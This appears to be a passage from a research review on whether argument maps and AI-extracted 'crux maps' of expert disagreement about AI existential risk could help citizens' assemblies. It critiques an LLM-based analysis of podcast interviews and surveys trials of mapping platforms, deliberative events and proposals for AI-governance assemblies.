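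The diagnosis of LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement also changed. In 2025, their only root divergence was whether people can control advanced AI through design, and the software classed it as a dispute about current facts. That classification is odd, because Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible concerns machines that nobody had built. The revision's questions about the pace of progress and recovery from failure are more specific, and an assembly could more easily put them to the two men.

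### Human checks and agreement between models

Two people checked 200 chains from 30 speakers for the revision. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the chains without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries the models had written, so they wouldn't have noticed if a summary misrepresented the interview.

The human check also covered only the extraction of chains. For the later steps, which produce the shares in the table, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, all three models agreed on whether a pair was contradictory 86% of the time. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in 74% of cases, and located it at the same place in the chains in 60%. Their labels for roots and derivatives both matched the final classification 73% of the time. This agreement is fairly good for a difficult task,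 but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

Some disagreements don't fit any of the five types. The models gave 31 of the 21,524 divergences a label outside the scheme, and the researchers sorted those by hand. In one, the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed over whether anyone could test the argument for AI risk. In another, the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagreed over whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to such events. The researchers recorded both as evaluations. An audience told that Cronin and Bostrom disagree about values would be misled, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. The models may have assigned other disputes of this kind to one of the five types without anyone noticing.

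### The guests

The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. In the 2025 version, more than 60% of the speakers on AI risk were academics or technology executives, about 88% were men, and few came from public policy. The mix of professions matters because people in the media and creative work were more likely than academics to be pessimistic, and industry leaders were more likely to be optimistic.

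Koçak and colleagues describe their material as expert conversations, but many of the guests aren't experts on AI. The pairs on existential risk include the film director Alex Garland with the television host Tucker Carlson, and Altman with the archaeologist Ed Barnhart. Each optimistic conclusion is paired with every pessimistic one, so a passing remark by Barnhart counts as much as a position that Yampolskiy has defended for years. The shares therefore describe disagreement among the people Fridman chose to interview. An assembly would learn more from comparing the specialists it planned to invite.

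### Inferred premises and unspoken values

A facilitator who suspects a hidden premise can ask the speaker about it, as the partners in a double crux do. Models working from a recording can't ask, so the premises they supply are guesses that the speaker may reject. The coherence assumption also favours the speaker, because the models repair a bad argument with whatever premise would make it work. The map may then show a sound argument that the speaker never made.

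In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that two models debating each other identified implicit premises more accurately than one model working alone. However, the models only had to choose between premises that the researchers provided. Working out a missing premise from an interview, without such a list, is harder.

Unspoken values are a particular problem for the study because its main finding is that the dispute about existential risk is not chiefly about values. Koçak and colleagues answer that the models can recover values that speakers leave out, as they did for one of the root divergences between Kuyda and Huberman. But the models can recover a value only if the stated argument depends on it. A guest can argue that catastrophe is unlikely without relying on any view of how much risk would be acceptable, so the models may miss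 the premise that matters most for policy.

The models tend to infer values that nearly everyone holds. In the 2025 chain for Yampolskiy, all five evaluations are inferred, and one is that the destruction of humanity is bad. Since LeCun would agree, adding that premise raises the expected share of evaluations without creating disagreement about them. The number of inferred values also depends on the instructions. In 2025, the models judged that speakers had left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, compared with 43% of evaluations in the revision.

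Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasons people give in public, which may differ from their private ones, and they don't judge whether any premise is true. They note that FRI's adversarial collaboration likewise traced the dispute over AI risk mainly to forecasts and general views of the world rather than moral conflict. In their view, the software gives a bystander "much of the same map" without months of meetings.

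The agreement between the two studies is some evidence, because they used different people and very different methods. But FRI ultimately asked how likely a catastrophe is, and most of the podcast guests in the comparison were arguing about much the same question. Values have little bearing on a probability, so neither study was likely to find much moral disagreement.

### Combining the arguments into a few questions

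Koçak and colleagues also had the models group similar chains from different guests into shared lines of argument, which they call mechanisms. There are 70 for existential risk. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would compete with humanity and displace it. On the optimistic side, ten speakers argued that AI has no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The number of speakers given for each mechanism lets a reader tell a common argument from an eccentric one, such as one speaker's claim that AI sexual devices are a step towards technology taking over mankind.

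The researchers themselves matched the two sides' mechanisms and placed them under five questions:

- How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge?
- Can people engineer motivation, alignment and control?
- Does the danger come from human misuse or from autonomous AI?
- Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it?
- Is precaution premature or already overdue?

An assembly could use this list as an agenda, but a different team might have drawn up a different one. The same researchers organised the dispute another way in 2025, tracing it to a single tension between seeing AI as something people design and seeing it as something that emerges unpredictably. This is close to Field's contrast between a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent.

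The fifth question also shows a problem with sorting people into optimists and pessimists. Both sides include a version of the Distraction Argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed. The optimistic version is that attention to AI doom crowds out more concrete harms, and the pessimistic version is that speculation about a superintelligent uprising distracts from the harm AI does now. The speaker who gave the pessimistic version is gloomy about AI but doubts that extinction is the right thing to worry about, and a map with two sides can't represent that view well.

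### Language models in live adversarial collaborations

Language models can also help people who have agreed to work together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used them in a dispute between two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the percentage of faces in a display that belong to an ethnic minority. The camps disagreed about whether the error is greater when that group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

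The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to find the central disagreements, and drafted experiments that could test them. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. Participants did overestimate more when the minority in the display was also a minority where they lived, and after seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues didn't run a comparison without AI, so the models may have saved time or made the process feel fairer without causing the agreement. Also, an experiment could settle this dispute within the life of the project, unlike a dispute over a forecast about 2100.

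*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) replaces the human opponents with language models. Each model represents one psychological theory and proposes experiments for which the theories predict different results. The system picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, a measure much like FRI's value of information. After each result, the system updates its confidence in each theory, and the models criticise their rivals and may revise their own claims. The tests included artificial data generated by one of three known theories, to see whether the system could identify which one.

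A similar system for AI risk would need each side to make precise predictions that researchers could soon check. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee control forever isn't such a prediction. He and LeCun would first have to agree on what they expect to see in the next few years, and a language model speaking for either of them couldn't commit him to an answer.

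## Trials in which citizens build or read argument maps

Analysts, forecasters and software have produced maps of the dispute over AI risk, but a map helps an assembly only if its members can use it. Popa, Blok and Wesselink (2019), in *Discussion structures as tools for public deliberation*, describe three barriers that keep lay people out of scientific policy debates. Academics write in specialised language, and they publish more on popular topics than an outsider could read. They also digress, brag, miss points and talk past one another, so a reader has to extract the arguments. The language barrier is high for AI risk, since Field's survey found that even many machine-learning specialists barely knew the main concepts.

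Popa and colleagues propose a "discussion structure", a diagram that shows both sides of a debate at once, one in white boxes and the other in black. Suppose Maria wants to eat at restaurant A (1-white) because it is cheaper (11-white), while John prefers restaurant B. John could attack her reason by saying that A has raised its prices (111-black), or he could concede that A is cheaper but reply that B is closer (11-black). Popa and colleagues call only the second kind of reply a rebuttal, while Adams and Brandt's map uses the word more broadly. The labels show how the points are related, and people in a meeting can refer to "111-black" without restating the point.

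They tried the method on an academic debate about whether scientists should take more responsibility for the effects of their work. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that irresponsible science could end in catastrophe. He conceded that nobody can know whether today's research puts humanity's future at stake, but replied that when so much might be lost, people should give more weight to disaster than to progress. The diagram shows that pointing out the uncertainty doesn't answer Jonas, because he has already conceded it. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which is the premise missing from Adams's map.

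Popa and colleagues built their diagram from four works and acknowledge that lay people couldn't be expected to select such works themselves. Building a map and reading someone else's are different tasks, and people may manage one without the other.

### An online debate among Italian party supporters

In 2012, supporters of Italy's Democratic Party discussed online how to reform the country's electoral law. Some used an ordinary forum, while others used the Deliberatorium, a tool based on IBIS and designed by Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each post on the Deliberatorium must make a single point, and the user must attach it to the right place in a tree of earlier posts.

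Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 640 volunteers to four groups of 160, balanced by demographic characteristics. For three weeks, two groups used the forum and two built maps. The participants were 48 years old on average, two-thirds were men, and 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians. Of the 640, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted something, a high rate given the rule of thumb that about 1% of an online community's members create its content. Map users were no more likely to drop out than forum users, although the researchers had expected the extra effort of mapping to drive people away.

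Reports of the experiment differ on how active the groups were. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Spada, Klein and colleagues) concluded that the format made no significant difference to how active participants were. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas, and that its users had a higher opinion of the collaboration. Map users made fewer self-referential arguments, and they viewed and rated other people's posts more. The reports may differ because they define activity differently, since people who write less can be just as active if views and ratings count.

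Forum users posted 290 ideas and map users posted 78, but forum users gave less than half as many arguments for or against each idea as map users did. The forum may still have contained more arguments in total, because it had nearly four times as many ideas. The researchers concluded that maps suit large groups, which come up with ideas easily but struggle to keep an argument going. An assembly on AI risk would be in a similar position, since the experts will already have supplied more claims than its members can examine.

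The maps needed much more supervision than the forum. Graduate students who already knew argument mapping checked every post before other users could rate it. They moved misplaced posts, corrected labels and messaged users whose posts needed rewriting, but took no other part in the discussion. This took 42 hours, mostly in the first week, while moderating the forum took three. The researchers then spent 160 hours turning the forum discussion into a map so that they could compare the two. Mapping therefore took less staff time than the forum when an organised record of the debate was needed, but more when it wasn't.

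Klein thought the map's logical structure made people more respectful of other opinions. But the participants supported the same party and knew researchers were studying them, so they might have been polite in any format.

### Commenting on the news

*The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) reports on Scholio, a randomised trial with more than 1,500 participants from around the world. The trial tested the Deliberatorium and Polis as places to discuss online news. The researchers class both as argument visualisation, although Polis is mainly an opinion map. They also gave some groups an exercise in taking other people's perspectives, which they hoped would increase empathy.

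The researchers expected both platforms to reduce participants' reported negative feelings during the experiment. Neither platform did so significantly, nor did the empathy exercise. Further analysis suggested that participants found the platforms unfamiliar and frustrating. Morrell, Smith and Spada explain in *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse* that Polis keeps interactions simple to attract more participants, so simplicity alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Participants' expectations may have contributed. A recruitment notice circulated through ECPR, an association of political scientists, told volunteers they would only have to fill in a survey and then read and comment on articles as they would in a normal newspaper or blog. People who signed up for that may not have wanted to learn a new way of arguing.

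*The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) reports a better result for maps, though the result concerns tone. More than 400 people discussed eight *New York Times* articles in a forum, and a matched group of similar size discussed them on a map in the Deliberatorium. Nearly all participants lived in the UK, and neither group had moderators. Google's Perspective software, which rates the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 1, gave forum posts an average of 0.19 and map posts an average of 0.14. Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum. Klein argues that people in a forum compete for attention, which they can get by being more extreme than everyone else. On a map, each point appears once, beside the others on the same question, so contributors have more to gain from being convincing.

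This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. Klein acknowledges that the software makes mistakes. It gave a sarcastic comment about a "quote unquote expert" only 4 out of 100, and gave 76 to a sympathetic comment that contained the words "big fat jerk". A format that asks for short, impersonal claims could lower the scores by changing people's vocabulary without making them more respectful. Klein's data may also overlap with Scholio's, since the two trials had similar designs and Spada, one of Scholio's leaders, contributed to both. The two results shouldn't count as independent evidence. If both are right, people may write more politely on a map without feeling better about the discussion.

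### Common difficulties for new mapmakers

Some designers have tried to make mapping easier by offering fewer kinds of box and arrow. Jeuris (2018) describes Socratrees, a website where users post only short statements, which can support or oppose one another. Jeuris invited friends, colleagues and members of online communities, some of them devoted to argumentation, to try it for six weeks. Eighteen of them added 128 statements, and 14 users answered a survey. Eleven commented that separating supporting from opposing statements gave a quick overview or made arguments easier to understand.

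Adding to the map was harder. A statement on Socratrees has to make sense on its own so that people can reuse it elsewhere, but many newcomers wrote statements that depended on their context. Some users also drifted from the claim under discussion, for example by raising second-hand smoke under "Governments should ban smoking" when it bears more directly on a ban in public places. Several survey respondents worried that the format required skills that mainly more educated people have.

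Users also got confused when they argued about relevance. Socratrees lets them open the link between two statements and debate whether one supports the other, but to do this they must keep track of three statements and two links at once. This is a serious problem for a map of AI risk, because many objections in that debate are to links, such as the inference from animals to machines.

The Dialog-Based Argumentation System (D-BAS) instead shows users a small part of the map at a time, as a conversation, and adds their replies to the map. In *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs*, Ebbinghaus (2019) used D-BAS to let computer science students at a German university decide how to spend €20,000 on improving their course. Fifty-two students joined the argument, though a few dominated it, and 142 voted on the proposals.

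Even with most of the map out of sight, students often misused the format. Some entered two arguments as one. Others wanted to add information that was neither for nor against a proposal, such as that another department already had coffee machines, but the map had no place for it. Many proposals also broke the published rules or were too vague to vote on, so Ebbinghaus had to add an unplanned phase to sort them out, and only eight proposals reached the vote.

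In a survey afterwards, students approved of the process and thought the result fair, perhaps partly because five of the eight proposals won funding. They gave the lowest ratings to the statement that D-BAS had given them a better understanding of the topic, with more than a quarter leaning towards "not correct at all". Ebbinghaus suggests that some found the system too complicated or lost track of the discussion as a whole. Every computer science student could answer the survey, including those who had only voted, which may have lowered the rating. But computer science students are probably more comfortable with this kind of software than the average citizen, so an assembly chosen by lot might find it harder.

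Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2021), in *Reason Against the Machine*, reviewed 85 publications on the design of online deliberation and found that argument maps can take a long time to learn and leave less room for ordinary conversation. In one trial they discuss, users needed a lot of help from moderators to add ideas in the right form, and took their normal conversations outside the platform. Some designers have responded by combining a map with a conventional comment section. Quinto (2021), in *Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good*, reports that extra visual aids improved people's experience of arguing together up to a point, after which adding more made it worse.

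Few studies in this field describe a cross-section of the public. Shortall and colleagues examined 62 case studies of particular designs, and only 33 gave the number of participants or test users. Thirteen gave the gender balance, and women were in the minority in nine of those. When researchers reported participants' education, it was nearly always at university level.

### Reading a finished map

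People who only read an argument map don't have to decide where a point belongs or how to phrase it. De Liddo and Buckingham Shum (2013), in *Improving Online Deliberation with Argument Network Visualization*, watched ten people, most of them university employees, search an online debate for solutions to a problem, connections between those solutions, and points of conflict in the wider debate. Five saw the debate as a network of coloured boxes and labelled links, and five saw the same content as an indented list.

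Four people found answers easily with the network and two with the list, and both incorrect answers came from people using the list. List users had to open several branches and scroll between them to make a comparison, and some felt lost. People who saw the network were often delighted with it, including some who said they normally preferred text to diagrams.

With five people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants could also find an answer without understanding it. One who succeeded hadn't paid attention to which boxes were solutions and which were evidence, and explained, "I was just looking for intersecting lines". Both groups saw arguments that someone had already sorted, so the study can't show whether a map is better than plain text.

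According to *Citizens’ Evaluation of an Online Argument Visualisation Platform for eParticipation*, most members of the public who used a platform for discussing the environment and climate change found it interesting and understandable, and would use it again. Others were frustrated, some of them by the logic of the maps.

Peters and Ziegele (2026), in *Through aggregation to deliberation?*, describe research on an "illusion of knowing", in which people overestimate their understanding of information that is easy to take in. A tidy diagram could have this effect. Peters and Ziegele also ran their own experiment, testing summaries of online discussions with 643 people. Summaries of the facts improved readers' factual knowledge more than summaries of the arguments or opinions did, although most differences between the three types were very small. A test of factual knowledge favours a summary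 of facts, but the result suggests that an assembly shouldn't rely on an argument map to teach its members the background.

To test maps directly, researchers would give some readers a map and others an essay with the same arguments. They would then ask both groups to recall the arguments, judge how balanced the material was, and identify the premise that divides two experts. Readers' opinions of a platform can't replace this comparison.

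### A one-page guide written by citizens

Much larger experiments have tested a short text that ordinary voters wrote for other voters. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon established in 2009 and other states have tried, a panel of about 20 voters spends four or five days studying an upcoming ballot measure and hearing from supporters, opponents and neutral experts. The panel then writes a one-page guide. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined 13 experiments from five US states, with 10,872 registered voters who had not yet voted. Researchers randomly chose which voters would read the citizens' guide, and the rest saw either the official voter guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and said how confident they were.

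Reading the citizens' guide made people's answers more accurate. The share of white voters who were both correct and confident was about ten percentage points higher among readers than non-readers, compared with seven points among Hispanic voters. Asian and Black voters also gained slightly less than white voters, and two middle-income groups gained slightly more than some other income groups. Neither people's faith in deliberation nor their existing knowledge explained these differences. Education, sex, age and interest in politics made no significant difference to how much people learned.

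The education result is encouraging because it suggests that voters can learn from material that others have prepared, whether or not they went to college. But the claims in the test came from the guide, so readers had just seen the answers. Some of the comparison group had read nothing, so any text on the subject might have produced part of the gain. The experiments also tested knowledge of facts, mostly on technical issues, so a reader could do well without being able to explain why two experts disagree.

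### A bot that adds missing arguments

A guide or a map can also show a group points it would otherwise overlook. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a chatbot that does this in live online conversations. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from 66 experts' answers. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with the list, picked an argument that nobody had mentioned, and asked whether the group had considered it.

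Vuk and colleagues ran two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, comparing groups with and without an AI bot that contributed up to three arguments of its own. Groups without the bot mentioned about 15 distinct arguments on average, and groups with it mentioned one or two more. The researchers also counted arguments that participants took up in response to the bot, so the groups may have been repeating its suggestions more than thinking of new ones. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

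The bot didn't make participation more equal. In the larger experiment, people in groups with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute. In most versions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, even though it covered more arguments. In the smaller experiment, the drop in representativeness was weaker, and there was no effect on people's sense of opportunity. The bot's messages may have disrupted the conversation, which lasted only ten minutes. A facilitator who keeps raising missing points from a map could cause similar irritation, and might do better to show members the gaps and let them choose which to discuss.

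### A public event on AI risk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how hearing arguments about AI catastrophe affected an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the book's case for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI systems trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

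About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if the companies developing it proceed largely unimpeded. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The mean rose by about six percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

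People who were new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also grew more than other people's. Kestin and Soares see the growth in confidence as further evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could also reflect the illusion of knowing, because the survey included no questions about what people had understood or which argument had changed their minds.

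The event had no control group, so its results cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the setting. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. The most useful comparison would be the same event with a sceptic like Brandt as the main speaker. If newcomers then lowered their estimates just as readily, an assembly would have good reason to worry about which expert speaks first and for how long.

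### Dividing the work in an assembly

The safest arrangement is for trained staff to build the map and members to read it, question it and point out what is missing. Members can still contribute new points if a facilitator helps to place them. In the Italian experiment, moderation took about eight minutes for each person enrolled in the map groups. Shortall and colleagues cite an estimate by Klein that online mapping needs one moderator for every 20 users, which would mean five for an assembly of 100. A facilitator is especially useful when someone objects to a link, because a member who makes a good point, such as "but machines aren't animals", shouldn't also have to work out which arrow it applies to.

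Members need preparation for working together as well as an introduction to the notation. *How Deliberation Happens*, a study of 19 deliberative forums, found that group building, in which participants develop shared norms for their discussions, did the most to improve their reasoning and was particularly helpful on complex issues. The finding is about deliberation in general, but a group that handles complex issues better should also find a complicated map easier to work with.

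None of these trials gave people a map of the dispute over AI risk. To use the map of Adams and Brandt's disagreement, members would have to identify the shared premises and notice the tension in Brandt's position. If organisers added a table of conditional forecasts, members would also have to work out why a single event could widen the gap between the two experts' forecasts. Researchers could test whether people can do this by recruiting participants by lot and randomly assigning them the map, an essay with the same content or a two-column list. They would ask participants about these points before asking how likely they think a catastrophe is.

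## Whether public deliberations on AI have used such maps

Citizens have deliberated about AI many times outside research trials. Connected by Data (2026), a group that works to give communities a say over data and AI, helped compile the PAVE Case Book, which has more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI. Four deliberations with published records relied on talks, expert hearings, picture cards and opinion maps. There is no sign that members of any of the four received a crux map, although one of the many other cases may have used one.

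### What organisers gave their members

The best-documented case is a Swiss assembly held in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends. The organisers had written to 7,000 people chosen at random, and drew the 40 from 177 volunteers, weighting the draw by age, sex, education and political views.

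On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI developed, how it works, and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Members then talked with two national politicians about regulation and digital sovereignty. On the second day, experts including Salathé and Olga Baranova, from the Swiss organisation CH++, gave presentations and took questions. Small groups wrote down the main lessons. The final report mentions no argument map, no list of cruxes and no session in which experts worked out why they disagreed.

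In an exit survey, 39 members rated the facilitators 9.7 out of 11 for taking opposing arguments into account and EPFL 9.8 for neutrality, even though an EPFL professor was a leading speaker. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI. These ratings don't show whether any member could have explained what two experts disagreed about.

The assembly gave little attention to the control of AI in its conclusions, although 63% of the 734 people who answered the recruitment survey were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members asked for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, but their five final issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations apart from AI output, and responsible use. The members may have cared more about those issues, or nobody may have given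 them a way to work on a question that divides the experts.

Organisers in Taiwan used an opinion map. Participedia describes a 2023 Polis survey on generative AI in which 403 people contributed 126 statements and cast 8,591 votes. The software sorted 260 of the participants into opinion groups. The organisers arranged the results by theme and used them as reference material in workshops, where facilitators led discussions of case studies. The votes showed which uses of AI people disagreed about, but people had to explain their reasons in discussion.

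*Recursive Public*, a report on another set of online deliberations about AI governance, also measured agreement. In a global exercise to set an agenda, at least 70% of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements. In a group of young people discussing regional and cultural differences, at least 70% agreed on only two of 51 statements. The difference may come more from the statements than from the participants, since broad priorities are easier to agree on than how AI should treat cultural differences.

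The smallest event came closest to identifying the need for a map. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026), the organiser's account, describes an hour with 31 people at a Women's Institute meeting in an English village hall. Participants chose pictures that matched their feelings about AI, watched a demonstration, and heard a five-minute talk on five possible futures, ranging from artificial general intelligence to a burst investment bubble.

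Davies wasn't sure the talk was balanced. He didn't want to end on a fear, so he tended to follow each fear with a hope, and one participant thought this made the presentation too positive. He suggests showing attributed quotations from different sides of each debate, which people could look back at. Seeing both sides at once would fix the problem of order, but it wouldn't show which premises the two sides share or which one would change a speaker's mind.

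### Earlier official uses of argument maps

Government bodies and news organisations tried argument maps long before these events. Several used Debategraph, which Peter Baldwin, a former Australian minister for higher education, founded with David Price. In 2009 the British newspaper *The Independent* used it to map the routes to peace in the Middle East, and the White House used it in a public brainstorm on open government. In 2010 the British Foreign Office published a map about nuclear weapons policy, and CNN used Debategraph for Christiane Amanpour's programme. It is unclear whether any of the maps affected a decision or helped viewers understand a dispute.

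*Providing Argument Support for E-Participation* (Macintosh, Gordon and Renton, 2009) describes a Scottish project on radioactive waste in which three focus groups of young people tried out argument maps. The maps were made with Compendium, a program based on IBIS, and combined background information with the evidence for and against each decision. They held people's attention and helped them learn when a facilitator worked with the group, but worked less well for individuals online, who had no help. Users suggested that a facilitator could edit the map as the online debate went on. Another drawback in online exchanges was that the maps did not show who held which position. A crux map for an assembly would have to show this, since its purpose is to compare named experts.

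Parmenides, a British website, took the opposite approach and hid the map. Its first public debate concerned the invasion of Iraq. The site presented the case for war as a structured argument, then asked users a fixed series of questions:

- Were the circumstances as the government described them?
- Would an invasion have the promised effects?
- Would those effects promote the values the government appealed to?
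- Could some other action achieve the same thing?

Users mostly only had to say whether they agreed. Users of an earlier program had to choose a form of counterargument from a wide range, and many were frustrated or unsure which to pick. The simpler design let the researchers see which step in the government's case people rejected. This is useful to a mapmaker, although a rejected premise need not be a crux. The researchers later added a debate on fox hunting and were still testing the system in 2009. Macintosh and colleagues describe no policy that changed because of either British tool.

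In the late 1990s, researchers opened Zeno, an online forum with argument maps and geographical data, to residents for two weeks during planning for a housing area and technology park near Bonn, Germany. The number of people who consulted it compared well with attendance at public meetings, but nobody posted anything. In Esslingen, also in Germany, a later version of Zeno made information easier to find and automatically recorded the debate. It also took up moderators' and planners' time, so Macintosh and colleagues suggest keeping such systems for especially controversial projects. In Greece, 14 people who had received training used a tool called Hermes to debate whether to allow non-state universities. They found it easy to learn and were willing to use it again.

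People used these maps most successfully after training or with someone sitting beside them, and an assembly can arrange either more easily than a website can. An assembly may also want to check a map against what an expert wrote. *PolicyCommons* describes a tool that makes this possible by linking each argument on a debate map to the original policy document.

### BCause

Staff at the Scottish focus groups had to prepare the maps by hand. BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University in Britain, is meant to reduce that work with AI. The European Union's research programme and the British government fund it through ORBIS, a project on deliberative democracy. The platform combines ordinary conversation with a simple version of the issues, positions and arguments of IBIS (Anastasiou and De Liddo, *BCause*, 2025).

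Participants can write directly on the platform or talk as usual in a recorded meeting. After a meeting, a moderator uploads the transcript and chooses how many positions the software should extract per issue (three to ten), how many arguments per position (one to four), and the balance between supporting and opposing arguments. The software proposes a structure, and the moderator corrects it before it becomes part of the online debate, where other people can add to it. At any point, the moderator can generate a report with summaries, a network of claims and premises, and the points on which participants agreed or disagreed most.

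This division of work would suit an assembly, because members could speak normally and leave the notation to staff. But BCause, like other versions of IBIS, doesn't identify cruxes. Its "most contested point" is the one that divides participants most.

The pilot that Anastasiou and De Liddo describe tested a different part of the system. Since February 2025, residents of Milan's Municipio 9 district have been able to report local problems through the messaging app Telegram, with a location and an optional photograph. A language model assigns each report to a municipal service, which is much easier than working out how an expert's premises fit together. The resident confirms or rejects the choice, and moderators can check reports before publication. Anastasiou and De Liddo call the arrangement effective but give no figures. They leave testing how accurately the system extracts arguments to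 future work, so an assembly that used BCause now would need a moderator who knew the subject well enough to catch its mistakes.

### Proposals for new assemblies

Several proposals from 2026 would create a use for maps of expert disagreement. The most ambitious is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), by the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. It followed a September announcement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that companies should slow the improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and both promised independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have.

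Landemore and Tang think that such promises won't end the race. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will go after the hare if they expect someone else to leave. Companies and countries might likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead, if they trust their rivals to slow down too. That trust requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

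Such an assembly would clearly need a crux map. Evaluators could report what a model did in a test, but experts like Adams and Brandt would still disagree about what the result meant. Members would have to understand that disagreement to decide how fast development should go.

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a broader three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people. Smaller groups would then deliberate online with AI facilitators, and finally local and national assemblies would lead to a global one. Landemore wants people to be able to examine the reasons behind the results, and suggests that a debate among several AI models might leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned. The plan doesn't mention expert witnesses or argument maps. It would begin by asking people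 what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Those questions depend less on expert forecasts than a decision about pace does.

Tang returned to the subject in an October interview. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls give only a broad idea of how the public might judge particular proposals. An assembly has time to ask which facts or forecasts would change its members' judgement.

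Researchers at the University of Edinburgh recommended in June 2026 that the UK create a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. Such an assembly could keep a map and update it as evidence came in, which would spread the work of making one over several meetings.

The Citizens' Track, an international campaign, is the most explicit about evidence. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks practitioners to create and share high-quality evidence and resources for public deliberations, and calls for "docking points" where international bodies would have to consider the results. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance. According to Connected by Data, it had no dedicated budget for this at the end of July. The Citizens' Track on AI website advertised design workshops for September. CSPO's *Catalysing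 community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an event notice from a research centre at Arizona State University, announced plans to create a toolkit in October. Such a toolkit could include a ready-made crux map, which hundreds of groups could then use.

### Where a map could enter an assembly

This analysis uses estimated times because there are no trials of these arrangements. Davies puts a full citizens' assembly at 30 to 40 hours, with 30 to 100 members and professional facilitators. That is enough time to use a map, but its usefulness depends on who sets the question. The Swiss members chose their five issues on the third day, after the experts had spoken. A map of catastrophic risk prepared in advance would have had little relevance to most of those issues. It would be much more useful in an assembly that starts with a fixed question, such as how fast companies should develop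 frontier AI.

Before choosing the experts, organisers could use a draft map to compare candidates' premises. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report both arrived at 2% from nearly opposite premises, and an organiser who looked only at overall estimates would treat them as interchangeable. Staff could interview eight candidates for an hour each, spend about a day mapping each interview, and give the candidates a week to correct the result. Two people could do this in about two weeks, without using any of the members' time. Members should still be able to ask for another speaker if they notice a gap.

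During the hearings, a facilitator could spend half an hour introducing the notation with an everyday example, then give Adams and Brandt 15 minutes each. An hour of joint questioning on one or two cruxes would follow. The facilitator would ask each expert what they expect to happen and what they would conclude if they were wrong, while a second person updated the map on a large screen. The Swiss assembly already edited its proposals this way, with members watching. Another half-hour at small tables would let people raise objections they didn't want to make in front of everyone. This would take two and a half hours in total, less than a tenth of the assembly's time. It would need a facilitator who could stop experts from giving speeches instead of answering, and such a person may be harder to find than someone who can draw the map.

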